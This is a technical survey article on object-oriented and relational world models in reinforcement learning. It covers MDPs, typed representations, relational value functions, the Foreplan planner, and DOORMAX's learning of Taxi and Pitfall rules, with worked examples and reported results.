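# Object-oriented and compositional world models in reinforcement learning agents

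## World models built from types and instances

An object-oriented world model is a predictive model that describes an environment as a set of objects and applies the same learned rules to every object of a given kind. Researchers build such models for reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from a numerical reward. With such a model, an agent that has learned how one crate moves when pushed should not have to relearn this for another crate, or for the same crate elsewhere in the room. These models are also compositional, meaning that they predict a whole scene by combining predictions for its parts. They can therefore sometimes predict a scene that never occurred in training, provided its parts did.

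### Markov decision processes and world models

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five components:

- a set S of states, the ways the environment can be
- a set A of actions
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that the environment moves to state s′ after the agent takes action a in state s
- a reward function R(s, a), the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s
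- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which lowers the weight of later rewards.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, and training aims for a policy with a high expected return. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is the discount factor. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, and the shorter route scores slightly better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

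The agent often receives only partial information about the state. For example, a camera image shows where a crate is but not how heavy it is. The crate's weight is then a latent variable, a quantity that the agent never observes directly and its model has to infer.

A model-free agent learns its policy directly from experience, or learns how much return each action tends to bring in each state and takes the best one. It does not predict the next state. A model-based agent has a world model, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) represents this as a single learned function that returns both predictions. Since the output includes a state, the agent can feed that state back into the function and simulate many steps ahead.

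Planning means using such simulations to choose actions. Murphy's overview distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the agent searches ahead from its current situation before each move, from background planning, in which the agent trains its policy on imaginary experience it generates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) as an early influential model-based system.

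Model-based agents usually need fewer real interactions than model-free agents, but they are prone to what Zidan and colleagues call model bias. If the learned rules are slightly wrong, long simulations drift away from reality, and the policy can learn to exploit the errors. In principle, an agent can also pair its learned world model with a new reward function and keep everything it knows about how the environment behaves, whereas a model-free policy is tied much more closely to the reward it was trained on.

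This definition does not require a world model to represent objects. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi with a world model that predicts only rewards, values and good moves. The model makes these predictions in an abstract space and never reconstructs the board, so there is no guarantee that it represents individual pieces such as bishops.

### Three ways to describe a state

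How much an agent has to learn depends heavily on how its model describes a state. *Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, distinguishes three levels of description.

The simplest way to represent a state is with a single indivisible label. This works for a thermostat with two internal settings and three possible room temperatures, which has six states. A richer description gives the values of several variables. Thirty true-or-false variables can distinguish 1,073,741,824 states, so listing the variables is much easier than listing the states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks that first appeared in 1999, calls this a factored representation. It is compact when each action affects only a few variables, because the model then needs to describe only the changes to those variables.

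The richest of the three describes a state in terms of typed objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An attribute is a property that takes a value, such as position or colour, and a relation is a true-or-false statement about two or more objects, such as "touches". Poole and Mackworth give the example of a university with 1,000 students and 100 courses. Recording whether each student passed each course takes 100,000 separate true-or-false facts. A single definition of how a pass depends on a grade covers all of them, and the agent can have that definition before it has a list of students.

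Shared types also reduce what an agent has to learn about movement. Suppose three crates sit on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and the agent can push any one of them in any of four directions. Each crate has 100 possible positions, so there are 1,000,000 joint positions (970,200 if no two crates may share a cell) and 12 actions. If the agent treats each joint position as an indivisible label, it needs a table of 12 million entries, and experience with one entry gives no information about the others. If it represents the state as a list of variables, it needs only six coordinates, and pushing crate 1 east changes only one of them, but the agent still has to learn separately how each crate moves. With a shared type, one movement rule covers all three crates: a push shifts a crate by one cell in the direction of the push, unless something blocks it. Adding a fourth crate raises the number of joint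 positions to 100 million but requires no new rule.

The saving is in learning. An agent that plans by simulation may still have to search through a great many of those arrangements.

### Types, instances, templates and groundings

A type is a kind of object whose members share the same attributes and rules, and an instance is one member with its own attribute values. In the grid, "crate" is a type whose attributes are column, row and colour, and the red crate in column 4, row 7 is an instance. Some authors call types "classes" or "categories". A model's ontology is the full set of types, attributes and relations it uses to describe the world.

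Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, define precisely how objects of the same class share rules. For every object O of class C, a single function p_C, shared by the whole class, gives the probability of O's next attribute values based on O's own attributes and those of all the other objects. In their StarCraft example, two marines fight three alien creatures called zerglings, and each unit has a health, a position and an action. The model needs only two functions for the five units, one for marines and one for zerglings. The paper also assumes a symmetry in which swapping all the attribute values of two zerglings leaves the prediction for any marine unchanged. The model's predictions then don't depend on which zergling is which, and it can take in more units.

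A rule stated over types or variables is a template, and grounding means applying it to particular instances at a particular time. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two variables, x and y. If the agent chooses "up" at time t, the template uses y's current position to predict where x will be one step later. Setting x = 1, y = 2 and t = 4 gives a grounded rule about where entity 1 will be at time 5, although the template itself contains no facts about entity 1.

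States can have templates too. *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs* (2021) uses three blocks, a, b and c, and the description "A sits on B, and nothing sits on A or on C". The capital letters are variables that the three blocks can fill in six ways, so this abstract description stands for six ground states. Whole problems can also share a description. *Vejde* (2025) describes a relational MDP as a collection of MDPs that share one description language. A room with three crates and a room with ten are different MDPs with different state spaces, but one typed model can serve for both.

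### Four kinds of novelty

Compositional generalization means predicting or acting correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, distinguish it from generalization to objects the agent has never seen. One of their test environments draws two cars at a time from a library of four, which allows six pairs. If every car appeared in some training pair, the model should also predict correctly for the pairs left out of training.

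"New combination" can still mean several things, and a typed model helps with them to different degrees.

- The scene may hold more instances, say ten crates after training with three. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) counts a change in the number of entities as compositional generalization. When planning runs entirely over templates, the number can drop out altogether: Wang, Joshi and Khardon (2011), in *First Order Decision Diagrams for Relational MDPs*, compute optimal policies that do not depend on how many objects there are.
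- An instance may combine attribute values that never occurred together. An agent that has pushed heavy red crates and light blue ones now meets a heavy blue one. A shared type is not enough here. The model must also have picked up that weight affects the movement and colour does not.
- Familiar objects may stand in a new layout. *Object-Oriented Dynamics Predictor* (2018) tested this without retraining, and a comparison model that predicted pixels was extremely accurate in its training environments and failed in the new ones. Several of the variations on the arcade game Breakout that Kansky and colleagues used are also of this kind: they move the paddle or add a wall, and leave the way objects move alone.
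- The rules may change, for instance if the floor ices over and crates start to slide. No recombination of old parts gives the right forecast, so this falls outside compositional generalization, and the agent has to learn again.

Even when a new scene follows the same rule as the training scenes, those scenes may not determine what the rule is. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, show this with traffic scenes made of signals, pedestrians and cars. In the true model, a car brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk" or if any pedestrian in its path is crossing, and with probability 0.2 the driver does the opposite. A rival model is identical except that it replaces "any signal" with "an odd number of signals". In the training scene, no car has more than one controlling signal, so the two models make the same predictions. If a new scene has two signals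 controlling one car, both showing "walk", and nobody is crossing, the true model gives a probability of 0.8 that the car brakes, while the rival gives 0.2.

Ejaz and Bareinboim generalise the example in a theorem showing that, for any model of this relational kind, some other model over the same types matches it on every training scene but disagrees with it on the unseen one. This is a worst-case result. A learner that favours simple rules might well choose "any signal", but the training data alone would not determine that choice. The learner also needs an assumption about how causes combine, and they work out which assumptions about causal structure are enough.

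### Two questions about goals

A world model's types and instances help an agent predict, and they may also affect what it pursues. An agent's goal target is the object, type of object or state of affairs in the world that its goal is about. Rewarding a warehouse agent for bringing crates to a loading bay, for example, raises two questions.

1. Can anyone identify the goal target? That means finding the part of the agent that stands for crates and establishing that the agent's behaviour depends on it, and not on something that merely accompanied crates in training, such as brown surfaces. Agents can remain competent in a new setting while pursuing something other than the intended goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.
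2. Does the target stay the same as the agent learns? A model that improves may split crates into two types, merge them with pallets, or adopt a different ontology altogether. A goal written in the old terms could then pick out different things, or nothing.

Types may help because a typed model represents "crate" as one named variable, which every rule about crates shares and a goal can refer to. The designers could define the reward as the number of crates in the bay, and the same formula would apply to crates that arrive years after training. With indivisible labels, the goal of having all three crates in the bay would be a list of labels with no visible connection to crates. If the bay has four cells and crates may share them, that list has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 labels, out of a million for all the joint positions. Researchers can also alter a named variable to test whether the agent's behaviour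 changes.

A model's types may not match the categories its designers intended. Kansky and colleagues rely largely on a separate vision system to decide what counts as an entity, and the entities in their experiments are surfaces rather than whole objects, so a goal attached to one would be about a surface. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by supplying the classes in advance, and leave learning them to future work. A model that learns its types from prediction alone will tend to group things that behave alike. If a cardboard box and a wooden crate move identically when pushed, nothing in the training signal separates them, even if the designers care only about crates. Full and empty crates may move differently and end up as two types. In both cases the model could predict movement perfectly, so good prediction is weak evidence that its types match the intended ones.

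### Chronology

Reinforcement learning researchers first represented objects using symbolic logic. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces relational state descriptions to Džeroski and colleagues (2001) and Guestrin and colleagues (2003). *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) introduced the object-oriented MDP. In a small taxi game, for example, a wall blocks the taxi in the same way wherever the wall stands. From 2016, the emphasis moved to learning object interactions from data. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists Interaction Networks (2016), the Neural Physics Engine (2016), Schema Networks (2017), COBRA (2019) and Structured World Models (2020), and names identifying objects and modeling their interactions as two difficulties they face. Many later neural models represent a scene as several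 vectors, called slots, each meant to describe one object. Another recent approach uses language models to write the rules as program code.

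## Relational reinforcement learning

An agent that has learned how crates move must still learn which moves are worth making. Model-free agents commonly learn action values, where Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The simplest way to store these values is in a table with one entry for each state-action pair. A table learned with three crates is useless when a fourth is added, because it has no entries for the new states. Relational reinforcement learning replaces the table with values or policies expressed in terms of object types and variables, so what the agent learned with three crates can still apply to thirty.

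### Decision trees with variables

Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens set out the approach in 2001. They described states as logical facts, such as "block 1 is on block 2", and used a decision tree in place of the table. They tested it on the blocks world, a standard planning exercise about stacking blocks, in which the agent did not know beforehand what its actions would do.

The tests in such a tree contain variables. Suppose the goal is to put block A on block B, success brings a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The tree might first test whether the action moves A onto B and, if so, return a value of 1. Otherwise, it might test whether the action removes the last block in the way and, if so, return 0.9, because the goal is then one step away. A and B can stand for any two blocks, so the agent can reuse the tree when the goal involves a different pair.

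It is less clear that the tree works with more blocks. The correct value is 0.81 with two blocks in the way and 0.729 with three. Each value needs its own leaf, so a tree grown on short towers has no correct leaf for tall ones. Fern, Yoon and Givan report in *Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* that early relational value functions, whether based on regression trees, comparison with stored examples, or graph kernels, did not generalize well over varying numbers of objects. That assessment is about two decades old. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later system, RFQ (2020), that fits action values with ensembles of relational trees.

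### One value function per class

These trees do not predict the next state. *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) instead starts from a known world model. Its aim is for an agent to plan in a few small environments and then act in larger ones without planning again.

Their relational MDP begins with a schema, which holds for every environment in a domain. The schema lists the classes (their word for types) and gives each class:

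- its attributes. In the strategy game Freecraft, a peasant has one of four tasks and one of three health levels, so 12 possible states
- its links to other objects, such as the barracks a peasant is building
- the actions its members can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of an object's next state from its own state and action and those of the objects linked to it
- a reward that depends on the object's own state and action.

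A particular environment, called a world, specifies the objects and the links between them. The schema and the world together determine an ordinary MDP. Because an object can have any number of links, the transition rules use counts. For example, the chance that a barracks is finished depends on how many peasants are building it, not on which ones. For the Freecraft tests, the researchers designed the rules themselves after consulting a "domain expert". Work on object-oriented MDPs addresses how to learn such rules from experience.

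The agent's estimate of how good a state is, its value function, is a sum over objects in which all members of a class share one function:

V(s) = Σ_C Σ_{o in C} V_C(s_o)

Here s_o is the state of object o, and V_C is the function for class C. Suppose a running computer is worth 10 and a failed one 4. A network of three computers, two of them running, is then worth 10 + 10 + 4 = 24. A network of thirty with twenty running is worth 200 + 40 = 240. The agent needs only the same two learned numbers to evaluate the larger network. To choose an action there, it uses the schema to predict the result of each action, adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of that result, and takes the action with the highest total.

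An object's term can also depend on its neighbours. For example, a footman's term might depend on its own health and that of the enemy it is fighting.

### Fitting the values

Guestrin and colleagues find the numbers with a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the class-level values, such as the 10 and the 4. The program minimizes the average value of the starting states over a sample of worlds, subject to this condition for every sampled world, every state s and every action a:

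V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The condition keeps V(s) from falling below the value of any action, and the minimization lowers it towards that bound. The result would be exactly the optimal value function if every state had its own unknown, but with class-level unknowns it is an approximation.

There are far too many conditions to write out. In one of the network problems, n computers give 9ⁿ states and 2ⁿ joint actions, so 20 computers give about 10¹⁹ states and a million joint actions. The method can break the conditions into small pieces because each computer's next state depends on only a few others.

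The program also cannot include every possible world. Guestrin and colleagues prove that a sample of worlds is enough if the probability of a world with n objects falls off exponentially in n. The required sample size is polynomial in the number of class-level parameters, 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ), ln(1/δ) and two constants that describe how fast large worlds become rare. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error then exceeds that of a fit to all worlds at once by at most ε times the maximum reward per object.

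This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It compares one class-level sum with another, so if no such sum fits the domain, sampling more worlds won't help. The error is an average weighted by how often each world occurs, so it can still be large in a rare, very large world. The number of sampled worlds required is polynomial but can still be high. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the explicit formula in the paper's appendix gives more than ten million.

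### Tests on networks and a strategy game

In practice, far fewer worlds were enough. For each of several network layouts, Guestrin and colleagues fitted class-level values on five sampled networks of up to 20 computers. On a new network, they compared the policy based on these values with one based on values fitted to that network alone. Over eight such sets, the two policies performed almost equally well.

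The computers differed in value, so the researchers fitted a separate value for each computer in the training networks and used a regression tree to group computers with similar values. In a layout with three chains extending from a central server, the tree found three subclasses: server, intermediate and leaf. The server had the highest value because its failure can spread through the whole network, and the leaves had the lowest because they cannot bring down any other machine. These groupings depend on both the reward and how the machines behave. An object may also have a high value only because it helps protect others, so the values alone are not enough to identify what the agent's goal is about.

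Freecraft, an open-source version of the game Warcraft, was a harder test. The agent planned with a rough model of the game, and the researchers then ran its policy in the actual game. In the tactical task, equal numbers of footmen and enemies fought, each with five health points. The agent planned for three against three. Its footmen all attacked one enemy, switched one at a time to another as the first weakened, and won. Planning for four against four was infeasible, but the agent won that battle too by reusing the class-level values from the smaller one. It narrowly lost at five against five. Guestrin and colleagues attributed the loss to the units' positions, which their model left out and which matter more in larger battles.

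In the strategic task, the agent had to gather gold and wood, build a barracks, train footmen and kill a strong enemy. It planned in a small world with two peasants and two footmen, which had about 10⁶ joint state-action pairs. It then played without replanning in a larger world with nine peasants and three footmen, which had more than 10¹³. In the small world it attacked with two footmen, lost both, and killed the weakened enemy with a third. In the large world it waited for three footmen before attacking and lost only one. The paper describes these games without giving win rates, so it shows that such transfer is possible but gives little evidence of how reliable it is.

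### When the values do not add up

A sum over objects treats each object's contribution as independent of the rest, apart from any neighbours its term includes. This is inaccurate when many objects compete for one resource. Suppose a running computer yields a reward of 1 per step and never fails again. With γ = 0.9 it is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, as in the earlier example. If one technician can repair one failed computer per step, the first in the queue is worth 9, the second 8.1, the third 7.29, and so on. The failed computers together are worth less than 90, however long the queue is.

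If each failed computer counts for 4, the sum is too low for queues of up to 19 and too high from 20 on. At 100 failed computers it gives 400. The error also affects decisions. When nothing else is broken, the agent loses 1 from a failure, since the repair comes at once. With 100 computers already waiting, it loses almost 10. The sum puts both losses at 6, so an agent that could give up 3 to prevent a failure would do so in both cases, even though in the first it would give up more than it saved.

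Guestrin and colleagues describe further limits of their method, which relies on objects of the same class being interchangeable, at least after the split into subclasses. It is probably inefficient where many objects interact strongly and constantly, as in robot football, or where the reward depends on many objects at once. Links between objects also cannot change within a world, so the method cannot handle the blocks world, where every move changes which blocks are on which. *Vejde* classes Guestrin's work as object-oriented rather than relational, because its states contain objects but no explicit relationships.

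### Learning the policy instead

The technician's best policy in the queue example is to repair any computer that is down. This policy is very simple, even though the values are not. Karia and Srivastava (2022) make this point in *Relational Abstractions for Generalized Reinforcement Learning on Symbolic Problems* with a similar network problem, where computers can fail again. The policy "reboot any computer that is not running, or do nothing" earns a very high reward there for any number of computers.

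Fern and colleagues built their method on this observation. The agent uses a simulator to try every action from each state, follows its current policy for a while, and averages the returns. It then searches for relational rules that reproduce the better choices, and repeats the process with the new rules. Random exploration rarely reaches the goal in large planning problems, so training begins with goals that lie a few random actions from the start and gradually moves to more distant ones. The resulting policies often did well on planning-competition problems, but the method needs a simulator and does not learn one.

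Karia and Srivastava also used action values but computed them from different inputs. Their method automatically generates many descriptions of objects, such as "is running". For each description, a neural network receives the number of objects that fit it and whether the object about to be acted on fits it. The input has the same length for any number of computers, so one network can score actions in problems of any size. Because the network is nonlinear, its estimate can level off as the queue grows, which a plain sum cannot do. They trained the network on small problems before larger ones, which often cut the experience needed on large problems by several orders of magnitude.

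More recent work uses graph neural networks, which pass information along the relations between objects. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) attributes these networks' remaining failures on its benchmarks to two causes other than the learning algorithm. The networks cannot express some of the distinctions a policy needs, and in some domains no general policy is optimal, so an agent must give up some reward to use one policy for every problem size.

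### Planning without naming objects

If the world model is already written in terms of types and variables, an agent can also plan in those terms and never list the objects. Sanner and Boutilier (2008), in *Practical Solution Techniques for First-order MDPs*, illustrate this with BoxWorld, where trucks carry boxes between cities. In their simplest version the agent receives 10 at every step while at least one box is in Paris. Loading and unloading work with probability 0.9, driving always works, and γ is 0.9. Even with three boxes, three cities and two trucks, the grounded problem has 21 true-or-false facts and over two million states. The optimal policy for any number of objects fits in a short list, in which the agent uses the first line that applies:

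| Situation | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Some box is in Paris | do nothing | 100 |
| Some box is on a truck in Paris | unload it | 89 |
| Some box is on a truck elsewhere | drive to Paris | 80 |
| Some box is in a city with a truck | load it | 72 |
| Some box is in a city without a truck | drive a truck there | 64.7 |

The top value is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Unloading leads there with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes nothing, so its value V satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × V), which gives 89. (The same calculation gives 71.3 and 64.2 for the last two lines, slightly below the printed values. Their order is unaffected.)

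The planner derives the list by regression, working out what must have been true before an action for a given description to be true after it. If some box is in Paris after the agent unloads box b from truck t, either a box was already there, or b was on t and t was in Paris. The planner repeats this step for each action, attaches probabilities and discounts, and keeps the highest value for each description. This took 15.7 seconds on a 2 GHz Pentium.

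Regression keeps producing longer logical descriptions, some of them contradictory, and the planner needs a theorem prover to prune them. No procedure can detect every contradiction in general, so the prover runs under a time limit. Rewards that depend on all objects cause a worse problem. If the agent is rewarded only when every box has reached its destination, a state's value depends on how many boxes are still out of place. A plan that looks t steps ahead then needs at least t separate cases, and no finite list of cases covers every number of boxes. Sanner and Boutilier avoid this problem by valuing each box separately and adding up the results, but this gives no guarantee on the error.

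Sanner and Boutilier tested an approximate version on problems from the 2004 and 2006 planning competitions. On BoxWorld with 5 and 10 boxes, it scored 433 and 366, while a planner that assumed each action would have its most likely outcome scored 425 and 346. With 15 boxes, it scored 0 and the planner scored 279, because it could look only seven steps ahead and the problem needed eight. It also had to be given basic facts, such as that a box cannot be in two cities at once. Sanner and Boutilier acknowledge that methods that learn from sampled problems were doing better by then, and suggest combining the two approaches. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) does something similar by regressing goals through demonstrations, then replacing the specific objects in the resulting rules with variables.

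### Counting interchangeable objects

*Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions* (Marwitz, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foreplan, a planner that includes counts of interchangeable objects in the state. In the paper's main example, a mayor fights an epidemic by banning some citizens from travelling. If the citizens are interchangeable, the planner only needs to track how many are sick, how many are travelling and whether there is an epidemic. For 20 citizens, this reduces 2⁴¹ states, about two trillion, to 21 × 21 × 2 = 882. The mayor's possible actions also fall from about a million subsets of citizens to at most 121 combinations of how many travellers and how many non-travellers to restrict.

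The counts contain all the information needed for the prediction. To find the probability that three of five sick people recover, Foreplan computes the probability for one set of three and multiplies it by ten, the number of possible sets. Some properties must be counted jointly. If the chance of recovery depended on whether the sick person was travelling, the planner would have to count sick travellers separately from sick people at home. Foreplan's running time is polynomial in the number of objects but exponential in the number of separate counts and in the largest number of properties combined in one count.

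Marwitz and colleagues compared it with two existing methods and tested an approximate version that again represents the value function as a weighted sum. The table gives the largest problem each method solved within the time limit.

| Problem | Symbolic value iteration | Approximate linear programming | Foreplan | Approximate Foreplan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic: citizens (2 hours) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 191 |
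| Fully connected network: computers (2 hours) | 11 | 12 | 64 | 94 |
| BoxWorld, three cities: boxes and trains (15 hours) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 30 |

The network result is the most striking because every computer affects every other, and Guestrin and colleagues expected their decomposition to fail on problems of this kind. Exact Foreplan gains much less on the epidemic, and on BoxWorld it handles no larger problems than approximate linear programming does. Approximate Foreplan chose a wrong action in at most 2.98% of cases in epidemics of two to ten citizens, and made no errors in networks of up to nine computers. There is no such check for the largest problems.

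Foreplan also has to solve its linear program again when the number of citizens changes, whereas the BoxWorld list works for any number of boxes. Foreplan depends on the objects being interchangeable in both the reward and the transition rules. If the mayor cares more about one citizen's health than about the others', that citizen needs a separate group, and if every citizen matters differently, counting does not simplify the problem.

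## Object-oriented Markov decision processes

Guestrin's planner and Foreplan both start with rules for how objects behave. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent must learn these rules by acting. Diuk and colleagues designed the object-oriented MDP for this purpose. Much like Guestrin's relational MDP, it describes an environment in classes and attributes, but it states the transition rules in a form that an agent can learn from few observations. Diuk and colleagues also developed a learning algorithm, DOORMAX, and proved a bound on part of the experience it needs.

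### Classes, relations, conditions and effects

The main example is Taxi, a standard test problem that Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2000. A taxi in a 5 by 5 grid with walls has to pick up a passenger at one of four marked locations and drop the passenger off at a destination, which is one of the same four. The agent has six actions: driving north, south, east or west, picking up the passenger, and dropping the passenger off. The taxi can be in 25 cells, the passenger can be at any of the four locations or in the taxi, and there are four destinations, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

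An object-oriented MDP describes such a problem with five ingredients:

- Classes, which are types. The small Taxi grid contains one taxi, one passenger, one destination and 26 walls.
- Attributes. Every object has a position, and the passenger also has a true-or-false attribute, in-taxi.
- Relations, each defined between two classes. The relation touchN(taxi, wall) is true when a wall is exactly one cell north of the taxi, and touchS, touchE and touchW cover the other directions. The relation "on" is true when two objects share a cell.
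- Effects. An effect is a single operation on a single attribute. It either adds a number, as in "add 1 to the taxi's y", or sets a constant, as in "set in-taxi to true".
- Conditions. A condition lists what must be true and what must be false for an action to have a certain effect. North adds 1 to the taxi's y on condition that touchN(taxi, wall) is false.

That one rule about North covers all 26 walls. The agent recomputes the relations from the objects' positions at every step, so they can change as objects move, unlike the links in Guestrin's relational MDPs. The learned model therefore only has to predict attributes. If it predicts that the taxi will be in column 4, the definitions of the relations determine whether the taxi will touch a wall there.

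### How DOORMAX learns

DOORMAX stands for Deterministic Object-Oriented Rmax. "Deterministic" means that each action has exactly one possible outcome in each state. Rmax is an older algorithm whose exploration method DOORMAX uses.

The agent first turns each state into a binary string, with one digit for each true-or-false term. Taxi has seven terms, in this order: touchN, touchS, touchE and touchW between taxi and wall, on(taxi, passenger), on(taxi, destination), and in-taxi. Suppose the taxi is at column 2, row 4, with walls to its north and west and the passenger aboard. The string is then 1001001. The fifth digit is 0 because the example does not count a riding passenger as "on" the taxi. The agent now drives east twice.

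| Taxi before | String before | Taxi after | Effects that would explain the change in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1001001 | (3, 4) | add 1, or set to 3 |
| (3, 4) | 1000001 | (4, 4) | add 1, or set to 4 |

"Add 1" fits both moves, so DOORMAX merges the two strings that preceded them. It keeps the characters that agree and replaces those that differ with an asterisk, which matches either value. The result is 100\*001, which means a wall to the west makes no difference to driving east. Further moves turn other irrelevant terms into asterisks, until the condition is \*\*0\*\*\*\*, which requires only that there is no wall to the east.

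DOORMAX keeps both explanations of a change until the data contradict one of them. It allows at most k different effects for each combination of action, attribute and effect type, and k = 1 is enough for Taxi. "Set to 3" and "set to 4" are two different effects, so with k = 1 the algorithm rules out constants as an explanation of how East changes x. It also discards an effect type if two different effects of that type have overlapping conditions, because some state would then have two outcomes.

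If an action changes nothing, DOORMAX stores the string as a failure condition for that action. A taxi that tries to drive north from any of the three cells on this route hits a wall, so DOORMAX adds 1001001, 1000001 and 1010011 to the list for North. (In the last cell the taxi also touches a wall to the east and has reached the destination.) DOORMAX does not merge failures, so each one applies only to states with exactly the same string.

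To predict the outcome of an action, the algorithm checks whether the current string is among the failures. If it is, the algorithm predicts no change. Otherwise, it applies the effects whose conditions match. If nothing matches, or if two matching effects would give an attribute different values, it treats the outcome as unknown.

When the agent plans, it treats every unknown outcome as a move to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward, so untested situations are attractive. In the example, the agent had tried East only in a state with the string 1001001 before its second move. The new string, 1000001, did not match, so the agent planned as if driving east again would lead to the imaginary state. Once the agent has tried such a move, the bonus disappears, leaving only the reward for delivering passengers.

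### Three assumptions and a bound

The method depends on three assumptions:

1. For a given action and attribute, all effects are of the same type. East always adds to x, and never sets it to a constant.
2. For a given action, attribute and effect type, there are at most k pairs of a condition and an effect. No effect appears in two pairs, no condition contains another, and the number of terms in a condition has a known limit, M.
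3. The values of an attribute before and after an action determine a single effect of each type. A change from 2 to 3 is either "add 1" or "set to 3".

The second assumption is the most restrictive because it rules out conditions joined by "or". Suppose walls let a taxi through whenever it carries a passenger. North then works if there is no wall or the passenger is aboard. The agent might succeed once from 0000000 (no wall, no passenger) and once from 1000001 (wall, passenger). Merging these gives \*00000\*, which also matches 1000000 (wall, no passenger). DOORMAX would then predict that the empty taxi drives through the wall, unless the agent had already failed in a state with that string.

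If the assumptions hold, there is a limit on how often the agent can observe a change that it could not predict. For one action, one attribute and one effect type, the limit is nk + k + 1, where n is the number of terms. The proof counts the occasions on which the model can change:

- An effect can be new at most k times.
- Each of the n terms in each of the k conditions can turn into an asterisk only once, which allows nk more changes.
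- The algorithm can discard the effect type once.

Taxi has n = 7 and k = 1, so the limit is 7 + 1 + 1 = 9. DOORMAX considers two effect types, adding and setting, which doubles the limit to 18. The two types may also conflict once, in which case DOORMAX drops one, so the total for how East changes x is 19. This total is the same whatever the size of the grid, while a table of outcomes for the small grid has 500 × 6 = 3,000 entries.

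The bound excludes failures, which can be far more numerous. If a lock has n switches and opens in only one setting, each failed attempt rules out just that setting, so the agent may need to try nearly all 2ⁿ settings, which is 128 for seven switches and more than a million for twenty. Diuk and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case involves an exponential number of failures before the first success. A variant of an earlier algorithm, SLF-Rmax, has a worst-case guarantee that grows as n to the power M, which is manageable when conditions are short. Diuk and colleagues found DOORMAX faster in practice and conjectured that running the two in parallel would combine their advantages.

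### Results on Taxi and Pitfall

Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with Factored Rmax, which explores in the same way but describes the state as a list of variables. They used the 5 by 5 grid and a 10 by 10 grid with different walls and eight passenger locations. Each agent played episodes from random starting states. After every episode, the researchers tested the agent's policy from six fixed starting states. They recorded how many steps the agent took before its policy was optimal from all six, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

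| | 5 by 5 | 10 by 10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 500 | 7,200 | 14.40 |
| Steps, DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.55 |
| Steps, Factored Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 |
| Time per step, DOORMAX | 13.88 ms | 293.72 ms | 21.16 |
| Time per step, Factored Rmax | 43.59 ms | 306.71 ms | 7.03 |

The larger grid has over 14 times as many states, but DOORMAX needed about 50% more experience. Factored Rmax had to learn the effect of North separately for each row, and the effects of East and West separately for each cell, because walls make their results depend on both coordinates.

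DOORMAX's computation time per step, however, rose 21-fold on the larger 10 by 10 grid, faster than the number of states, and was almost as long as Factored Rmax's. The agent still had to plan over thousands of individual states. Multiplying steps by time per step gives a total for that grid of about four minutes for DOORMAX and about an hour and 40 minutes for Factored Rmax.

Both algorithms started with prior knowledge. Factored Rmax received a graph of which variables influence which, and two extra features indicating whether the passenger was in the taxi and whether the taxi was at the destination. DOORMAX received the touch relations, which are exactly the information needed to predict whether a move succeeds. Diuk and colleagues attribute the performance gap to the difference in representation. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of describing the world as objects from that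 of supplying four well-chosen facts about walls, since a factored learner with those four facts might have done much better.

Their other test was the first screen of Pitfall, a 1982 Atari game in which a man runs and jumps past obstacles. The game is deterministic and always starts in the same state. A modified emulator identified objects from clusters of colour and sent their positions to the agent. The objects belonged to six classes: man, hole, ladder, log, wall and tree. The researchers added diagonal touch relations to handle stepping on and off ladders. They also defined seven actions, such as WalkLeft, each lasting several frames.

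In a single run, DOORMAX learned an optimal policy for crossing the screen after 494 actions, or 4,810 frames, including some spent exploring underground. When the game restarted, the man crossed the screen in the minimum of 94 actions. The learned rules are easy to read. For example, walking right while facing left turns the man around and moves him 8 pixels, and going up on a ladder raises him 8 pixels. Diuk and colleagues did not run another algorithm on Pitfall or try the learned rules on a second screen. The test therefore shows that the method can work on a real game once something else has found the objects, but it did not measure transfer.

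### When outcomes are uncertain

A single chance failure can cause DOORMAX to learn a wrong rule. If the taxi's wheels spin once on an open road, the algorithm stores the string describing the current conditions as a failure, and the published procedure never removes it. Diuk and colleagues noted that object-oriented MDPs can represent random outcomes, but they had no provably efficient way to learn them.

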